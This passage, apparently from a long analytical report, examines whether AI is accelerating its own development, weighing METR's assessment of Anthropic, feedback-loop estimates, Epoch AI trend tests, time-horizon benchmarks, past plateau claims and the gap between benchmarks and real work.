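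The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. In one estimate the paper cites, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the return to research to 2.1 and the strength to 1.2. But that estimate fits badly with the other numbers, because together with fourfold growth in compute it implies a gain of 24 ECI points a year, and Claude took more than a year to gain 16. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The strength is probably also rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

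### Faster progress that does not sustain itself

A one-off speed-up has a much smaller effect than a self-sustaining loop. If AI doubles research effort once and then helps no further, progress quickens at first, but improvements also become harder sooner, so the pace gradually returns to its old rate. With a return to research of 1, algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been. If efficiency normally triples every year, that is a permanent lead of about seven and a half months.

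AI may also help with only part of the work, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If training a model takes two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55% of the original. Even if that process needed no compute, the total would fall only to 50%. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If software gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, better software can at most double it.

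A loop with a strength below 1 can still raise the pace for good, provided that outside inputs keep growing. Each gain from outside the loop produces a further gain of 0.56 times its size, then 0.56 times that, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1/(1 − 0.56) = 2.3.

Capability would eventually grow at a steady rate, 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. This growth would still depend on outside inputs, so halving their growth would eventually halve capability growth. A doubling in the speed of AI progress therefore wouldn't show that it had become self-sustaining.

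### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the actual speed-up comes from the assessment METR published on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who also held about fifteen interviews. They studied the scores of unreleased models but did not try out the models.

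METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and found that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model because METR added newer, unreleased models.

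The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

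Weighing all its evidence, most of METR's team judged, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because AI needs only the skills that improve algorithms to speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress on those skills could accelerate while progress on broader ones does not.

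### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR worked from records and interviews, so it could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that lacked AI. It says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. To weigh other possible causes, it had data on headcount, spending on AI agents and code output, as well as staff surveys. It concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. That figure is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

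The people interviewed gave different accounts. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these polls very little weight because respondents put little effort into them, and because a person who works faster may still have to wait for a training run.

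Growth in the compute that researchers use to test ideas may also have contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more of it. He borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

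If labour and research compute both double, the pace of progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, which is 46% of that gain, so Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and someone could still credit AI with the extra compute, since by his account the company added it because of AI. But his point matters for forecasts either way, because a speed-up that requires more compute will weaken when compute runs short.

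Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, and it deserves less weight than the 1.9 figure, for which METR at least published an interval and the results of other methods.

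### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic had reached a more cautious conclusion three months earlier. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. A private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

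METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence.

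The two estimates are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it, while METR compared recent progress with past progress. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. In that case, Anthropic could still truthfully say in October that AI had not doubled its pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR, however, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration", according to a quote in Zvi's post on the assessment.

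### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, who also disputes the time-horizon charts, argued in September and October 2026 that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself and that adding agents in parallel quickly stops helping. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, a loop that weak would have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below their 0.56.

Their figure depends on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains, spread over the same 16 points, give a strength of 0.14 to 0.28, which is 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Thomas Kwa of METR argues for a higher figure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, this implies, on standard economic assumptions, that AI coding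 agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a way to estimate how much extra agents add to research effort. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, raising an input by 1% raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. If running AI agents takes a tenth of the budget, for example, 1% more agents would raise research effort by 0.1%, and ten times as many would multiply it by only 10^0.1, or about 1.26.

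Improving the agents also has a small effect by this method. The paper cites estimates that a one-point ECI gain is worth roughly as much as having 15% to 30% more agents. If agents took a tenth of the budget, each point would add 1.5% to 3% to research effort. That is five to ten times below the 15% threshold, the same gap Naam claims. But the tenth is only an illustration, because AI companies don't publish the real share. If agents took half the budget, the upper estimate would just about reach the threshold.

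There is some direct evidence that autonomous agents run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. By this analogy, adding more agents of the same ability would exhaust the easy improvements sooner but would not produce harder ones.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The models had up to $10,000 to spend, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. AI agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The test was hard because the models started from a program that people had already optimised heavily.

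Evidence from inside the companies is more favourable to a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. That gain could continue even if autonomous agents soon ran out of easy improvements. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

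OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It is unlikely to have done this if extra agents were useless. The rapid growth also suggests that budgets had lagged behind what agents could do. If so, an estimate based on budget shares would be too low. However, this evidence doesn't show that the strength of the loop is above 1.

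### Which estimates conflict

| Estimate | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9× |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Pace of research with AI, relative to without it | below 2× |
| Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | Their own productivity with AI, relative to without it | about 12× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) | 0.56 |
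| Naam | Strength of the loop, converted to the same scale | 0.1–0.2 |

The first three figures measure different things, so they can all be true. METR's 1.9 is also compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop does not sustain itself, because a strength of 0.47 would be enough to explain the speed-up even if AI had caused all of it. But the two sources are not independent, since Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR and both estimates draw on what Anthropic's staff reported or disclosed.

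Naam's figure conflicts with both. A loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually make progress 11% to 25% faster, whereas METR's judgments imply that AI has made it about 70% faster. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% this year, which is closer to Naam's range. Naam could still be right if much of Anthropic's speed-up was a temporary spurt as staff adopted new tools. METR thinks the newest models' scores make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but it has only a year of data since the change.

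If compute and other outside inputs began to grow half as fast, progress with a loop of strength 0.47 would eventually settle at about 95% of the pace it had before AI began to help, so AI would have offset almost the entire slowdown. With a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, it would settle at 56% to 63% of that pace. Progress would keep accelerating only if the strength were above 1.

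## Whether measured progress in language models has slowed

If diminishing returns had already outweighed the growth in compute and research effort, language models' scores would be rising more slowly than before. Epoch AI looked for a change in this rate in its April 2026 report, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*

### Epoch AI's out-of-sample test

The researchers used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, one they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one they built from WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve in code, with only five attempts and no outside tools.

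For each measure, they fitted eight curves to the scores available by a certain date, used each curve to predict scores over the next six months, and recorded the typical size of the error. They then added one more data point and repeated the procedure. A curve that merely fits chance variation in past scores does badly in this kind of test.

On every measure except WeirdML, progress sped up compared with a single straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The result held when the researchers selected the data points in other ways, including one that stops more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

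Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the test cannot distinguish a single change to a new, constant pace from a pace that keeps increasing. These two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at restricted conditions like WeirdML's. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the researchers could have missed a real change in the trend.

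The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The test was also much better at detecting a speed-up than a slowdown because of the curves Epoch AI chose. It constrained five of the eight so that a rising trend could only bend upwards, and a sixth was the single straight line. Only the other two, the pair of lines and a line with one possible break, could have shown a lower rate in later years, and none of the eight had a ceiling. Still, if progress had slowed before 2026, the upward-bending curves would have predicted no better than the straight line, but they predicted better on three measures.

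### The index since 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI, which tracks leading models with its own version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *METR Time Horizons* notes that the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so both rates are well above the earlier pace.

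The difference between 14 and 16.4 points a year is too small to show another speed-up. Since August 2025, it has added up to about three points, or two and a half months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. A slowdown would take just as long to detect. If the pace had halved in May 2026, the leading score in November would have been only 3.5 points below the trend.

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that went beyond METR's reliable range, was close to the ECI trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an outside estimate that puts its score at about 161 points, though he had heard this was slightly too high. The trend of 14 points a year, extended eight months from GPT-5, would give 159. On Anthropic's version of the index, however, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months.

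A reader of Todd's post pointed out that both figures come from the same Anthropic scores. The outside estimate converts them to Epoch AI's scale so that other companies' models can appear on the same chart. Anthropic had been behind on that chart, so its jump may have been partly catching up. METR later also found a larger speed-up among Anthropic's models than among all developers' models. Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models METR studied rule this out.

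### Doubling times by period

The next table lists estimates of how fast the 50% time horizon has doubled. METR's figures for the new tasks come from its Time Horizon 1.1 release (METR, 2026). The last row is a calculation from Ethan Mollick's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, published on One Useful Thing, which counts eight doublings from GPT-4 to the point where METR's measure reached its limit.

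| Period | Source | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| 2019 to late 2025 | METR | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| 2023 to late 2025 | METR, new tasks | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| 2024 to late 2025 | METR, original tasks | 109 days (3.6 months) |
| 2024 to late 2025 | METR, new tasks | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| 2024 and 2025 | *METR Time Horizons* | about 4 months |
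| 2025 only | *METR Time Horizons* | about 3 months |
| March 2023 to April 2026 | One Useful Thing | 4.6 months |

The two figures in the post *METR Time Horizons* closely match METR's own figures for 2023 onwards and 2024 onwards, so they may be the same estimates with the start dates moved a year later.

No row suggests a slowdown, but part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of starting date. GPT-4 was the best model for about a year, during which the leading horizon hardly changed. A line fitted from 2024 starts at the end of that lull, so its slope includes some catching up. Eight doublings by April 2026 average one every 4.6 months if counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, but one every 3.1 months if counted from March 2024, when GPT-4 was about to lose its lead.

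The early 2026 results also depend on the success rate used. Todd reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the post-2024 trend at 50% success, though well within the margin of error. At 80%, it was on the trend or slightly below it.

### Where METR's tasks run out

METR's chart can no longer show clearly whether the 50% horizon is keeping up this pace. To estimate that horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly solves and others that it mostly fails, but it has few of the longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less.

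METR's remaining tasks are of little use for distinguishing models with long time horizons. Under METR's formula, with the slope from its original data, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve 37% of 30-hour tasks, one with a 32-hour horizon 51%, and one with a 64-hour horizon 66%. If METR had ten such tasks, the three models would solve about four, five and seven of them on average. Chance alone could easily change any of those results by one or two tasks.

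Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, or nearly four doublings. METR's estimate, before a correction in March, was about 14.5 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that with one task more or fewer, it might have been 8 or 20 hours.

METR could add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of twenty such tasks would cost about half a million dollars, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

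In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the claim that Mythos Preview "broke" the chart. He rightly points out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95% success, since the limit mainly affects the 50% horizon. When that horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is only about three hours, so METR's tasks could still show a slowdown at 80%. However, faulty tasks distort results more at high success rates than at 50%.

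Converting other data into hours is a poor substitute. Mollick writes that other studies suggest a horizon of 17 weeks of work or more. At 40 hours a week, that is 680 hours, which is 5.3 doublings from the 17 hours he gives for April 2026. His post appeared about half a year later, so the horizon would have had to double every five weeks, roughly three times as fast as in 2024 and 2025.

METR has since relied on a wider mix of tests. For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of conceptual reasoning. In the update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues write in the title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

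Newsroom America reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Estimates of how long people would take are weaker evidence than timed attempts, so the longest horizons will remain less certain than those METR published in 2025.

The update also gives a rough measure of progress on work that a program cannot check. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will stay hard to establish, which would make a slowdown or a speed-up hard to detect.

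### Reports of a plateau since 2022

Marcus warned of a plateau in 2022. Press reports about Orion, then an unreleased OpenAI model, followed in late 2024. GPT-5 had a cool reception in August 2025, and around the turn of 2026 newspapers quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, on the chance of a "wall". The table compares the leading 50% horizon at about the time of each of these events with the leading horizon up to a year later, where METR could still measure it.

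| Report | Supposed limit | Horizon then | Horizon later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022 | Gains from scale alone | 30 seconds | 4 minutes (March 2023) |
| Orion, late 2024 | Gains from pre-training | 40 minutes | about 6 hours (December 2025) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Gains from one flagship model to the next | about 3.5 hours | at least 16 hours (April 2026) |
| Bengio, around the turn of 2026 | A possible future obstacle | about 6 hours | at least 16 hours (April 2026) |

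In every case the horizon then grew faster than the seven-month line predicts. But the four reports made different claims, and this growth does not refute all of them.

#### Marcus in 2022

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that making models larger might already be yielding diminishing returns. He cited research in which larger models showed little improvement in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus now says the essay was about the limits of "pure scaling", not about AI progress as a whole.

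The next year's results still count against him. By Lee's figures, GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 could do tasks that take four minutes. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, twelve months before GPT-4, so the length of these tasks grew eightfold in a year. GPT-4 came out before reasoning models, and much of its improvement probably came from a larger training run, although OpenAI did not disclose the run's size.

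His claim fits later progress better. He argues that much of the recent advance probably comes from tools added to the model, such as code interpreters and programs that verify its answers. If so, the horizon could keep growing even if scale alone had stopped helping much. He also considers unreliability the central weakness of these systems, and a chart of 50% success cannot show that they have become reliable.

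#### Orion in late 2024

In November 2024, press reports citing unnamed OpenAI employees said that OpenAI's Orion model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and was not reliably better at some coding tasks. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The reports concerned pre-training, but many readers took them as evidence that AI progress in general was ending.

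The evidence was weak even for the narrower claim, because it came from employees' impressions rather than published scores. A smaller improvement also did not show that returns had fallen faster than scaling laws predict. OpenAI increased pre-training compute by less between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the gain should have been smaller.

The broader claim that progress had slowed soon proved wrong. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl list the gains of 2025 on three sets of hard questions. The best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, written by experts in more than 100 fields, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, it rose from 75% to 85%, which nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer, from 3 to 1 to almost 6 to 1.

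They add that most of these gains did not require larger training runs. This supports the view that pre-training was no longer the main source of improvement, but improvement had not stopped. Todd notes the irony that Epoch AI dates its faster trend to 2024, when people were saying that pre-training had hit a wall.

#### GPT-5 in August 2025

In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore calls the launch of GPT-5 disappointing, and says that the model made only marginal gains on benchmarks over its predecessor and that many fans found it worse to talk to.

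METR's results at the time support part of this. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, against 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. That is a gain of about 50% in less than four months, or one doubling every six and a half months. GPT-5 therefore kept pace with METR's long-run trend but fell behind the faster one. Its horizon was over 30 times as long as GPT-4's, which was four minutes, but each step looked small because OpenAI had released several models in between.

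A reader of the thread cited GPT-5's 80% horizon, 25 minutes, as evidence against the AI 2027 scenario, whose curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. He could not see how any model would achieve eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and he was almost certainly right. Todd puts the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about an hour in February 2026, far below four hours, though METR had changed its tasks by then. GPT-5's result was evidence against a very fast forecast, but it did not support the idea of a plateau.

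The index did not slow down over the following year either, since OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year starts in the month GPT-5 came out. The complaint that GPT-5 was worse to talk to is a separate matter, because neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures that.

#### Bengio around the turn of 2026

Bengio told The Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", according to Landymore. He meant an unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution. He warned that this could cause a financial crash, because many investors expect advances to continue at about the current pace. He did not claim that progress had slowed or cite any measure showing that it had.

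In the same interview he called stalling "a minority scenario" and said continued progress was more likely. A few months earlier, he, Clare and Prunkl had likewise argued that the gains from reasoning training made further improvement more likely than a plateau. Headlines about the wall made the risk he had described sound more like a forecast.

Time horizons have grown since then, which is the outcome he considered most likely. That growth cannot refute a warning about an unlikely event, because someone who gives a 20% chance of a wall should expect no wall four times out of five. Less than a year of results had also come in by November 2026.

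### Pre-training alone

Measures such as the ECI and the time horizon combine the effects of pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools, so claims about pre-training need separate evidence. The AI100 panel's statement that scaling is running into data and compute constraints is partly a claim about pre-training, as is the levelling-off of base models in Ge and colleagues' second model. Both could be right even if the ECI keeps rising.

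Epoch AI's separate trend lines for models with and without reasoning training come closest to separating the effects. Models without it improved only a third to a half as fast, so pre-training alone would have brought much slower progress. But Epoch AI fitted a straight line to these models, and such a fit cannot show whether their progress had begun to level off. The difference between the lines also does not measure the contribution of any one method, because reasoning models benefit from pre-training too and several changes arrived within the same few months, including longer reasoning when answering.

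Mythos Preview is weak evidence that making models larger still improves them. It costs about five times as much to use, so Todd infers that it may be about five times as large. He finds two explanations most plausible for its jump on Anthropic's index: an unusually large training run and chance. If the training run caused the jump, pre-training was still improving models in 2026, but developers cannot count on another fivefold increase in size so soon.

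A more direct test is becoming possible. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published figures showing how the perplexity of its pre-trained models has improved over time, and has called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures prediction error. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A slowdown in pre-training would show up in these figures even if reinforcement learning kept pushing the ECI upwards. For a fair comparison, developers would have to test their models on the same unseen text and allow for differences in how the models divide text into tokens.

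## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A rising index is useful to an employer only if models that score higher also do better at the employer's own work. AI agents succeed much less often in ordinary work than their benchmark results suggest. It is harder to establish whether they are also improving more slowly there.

### How test tasks differ from ordinary work

The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, takes up five differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real ones:

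- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments.
- The agent has no other agents to coordinate or compete with.
- Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt.
- The surroundings seldom change unless the agent changes them.

In a workplace, Lee adds, a task often depends on other tasks and other people. Goals shift, it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is any good. He expects these complications to matter more as tasks lengthen from hours to weeks. If so, benchmarks will become less informative at the task lengths that the straight-line forecasts are about.

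METR tried to measure the effect by rating its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. Success rates were lower on the messier half, where no model in the original study, by Kwa and colleagues, succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. But the study also found that models were not obviously improving more slowly on the messier half. Even the messiest tasks could be scored by a program, so this was a mild test of messiness.

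Automatic scoring can also make models look better than they are. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge whether a model has fixed a bug in real software. In March 2026 METR found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' fixes that passed these tests. If they rejected half at every task length, no model could score above 50% by their standard, even on very short tasks. METR adds that agents might do better with more preparation or human feedback, which a programmer at work would normally get.

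### The people METR timed

Witkin's more serious objection is to the human task times used for the vertical axis of METR's chart. METR recruited engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts. For the 97 tasks from its largest set, it used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people with such similar connections.

The small number of engineers is less damaging than the possible bias, because averaging reduces individual errors but not a bias that all the engineers share. If one person's time on a task is typically off by a factor of two, the average of three people's times is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and many of these errors cancel across 97 tasks.

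The bias in the recorded times distorts the trend only if it varies with task length, and it might. METR counted only successful attempts, and the people who finish a very long task may be unusually fast. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. But METR also paid bonuses, which weaken this objection. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour received another $200 for succeeding and $400 more for being the fastest. Working an extra hour earned them $100 but risked the $400, so only people with no hope of being fastest had a clear reason to work slowly.

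The memorisation he points to could affect the slope, because about a third of METR's tasks have public solutions and newer models are more likely to have seen them in training. But leaving out those tasks shortens the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which changes far more than most, by less than one doubling. The whole trend covers more than a dozen doublings.

### How much success is enough

Marcus objects that 50% success is a low standard and that METR's chart covers only software. The chart gives no reason to think that Claude Mythos Preview can do most of what people do in 16 hours, or even watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

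How much progress a new model shows can depend heavily on the success rate used to measure it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Its 50% horizon was double that of GPT-5, released a few months earlier, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a much longer 80% horizon, though on revised tasks, so the pause at 80% was either brief or due to noise.

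Both critics accept that the 80% horizon has been growing too. Marcus says its curve has the same general shape at a much lower level, and Witkin says that models improve at a similar rate on both measures. Their objection therefore pushes the forecast dates back but doesn't imply slower growth.

Which success rate an employer needs depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking the agent's result takes a fraction c of that, and the person redoes the task whenever the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average human time is

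T × (c + 1 − p).

If checking an agent's work takes a tenth of the time needed to do the task by hand, an agent with 50% success cuts human work to 60%, and one with 80% success cuts it to 30%. If checking takes 60% of that time, the first agent makes the job 10% longer. So a 50% horizon is informative about code that has good tests, and much less so about work that is slow to check or where an unnoticed mistake does more harm.

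### What OpenAI and Google measured

Data from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems, because staff set the tasks for their own purposes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
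| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one. They answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time and built environments for training and testing models 29% of the time, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Their lowest success rate, 25%, was for writing the code that runs finished models, which is software engineering, the field with the most AI benchmarks.

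In an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It sorted the tasks by estimates of how long they would have taken a person, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

According to the September edition, researchers had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. The November figures are for work that agents completed alone. They may understate what agents can do, since a researcher may step in just to save time. They may also overstate it, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports.

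OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Such changes could raise the success rate if researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, or lower it if they begin to trust agents with harder work. The September edition notes a shift towards higher-level and longer tasks, so researchers were handing over at least some harder work.

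Google is more cautious about the overall effect. Google DeepMind's safety report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved. Automating those components may not speed up a whole project, because the project can depend on steps that agents still do badly.

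### Naam's comparison

Naam compared the companies' data with the benchmarks in November 2026. He estimated the length of the tasks that agents inside each company could complete with 80% success, then converted the ECI scores of the matching models into METR-style horizons. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

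A second comparison uses the leading model on 1 September, whichever company made it. Its converted horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If we place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through the two points for each month, we get the following horizons.

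| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure at 80% is close to Naam's 12 minutes. Both rely on OpenAI's data, so the comparison checks his arithmetic but not the data.

#### Is the ECI a poor bridge?

Naam lists three objections to his comparison, including that the ECI may not be the right measure to convert. For the newest models, the conversion extends a formula beyond the range that METR's data could test.

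But the converted horizons would have to be about five doublings too long to account for all of a 33-fold gap. METR's own measurements also suggest a large gap. Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and roughly three hours at 80%, and three hours is 15 times OpenAI's internal figure. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic made that model, but it was older than the ones OpenAI's staff were using in October. A better conversion might halve the gap but probably wouldn't close it.

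#### Is Anthropic far ahead?

Another objection is that agents may do much better inside Anthropic. METR's assessment, which Zvi takes as confirmation that research there is speeding up, gives this some support. A lead for Anthropic could help explain why the best model on the market is so far ahead of OpenAI's internal horizon, but not the 33-fold gap, because both sides of that comparison concern the models used at OpenAI.

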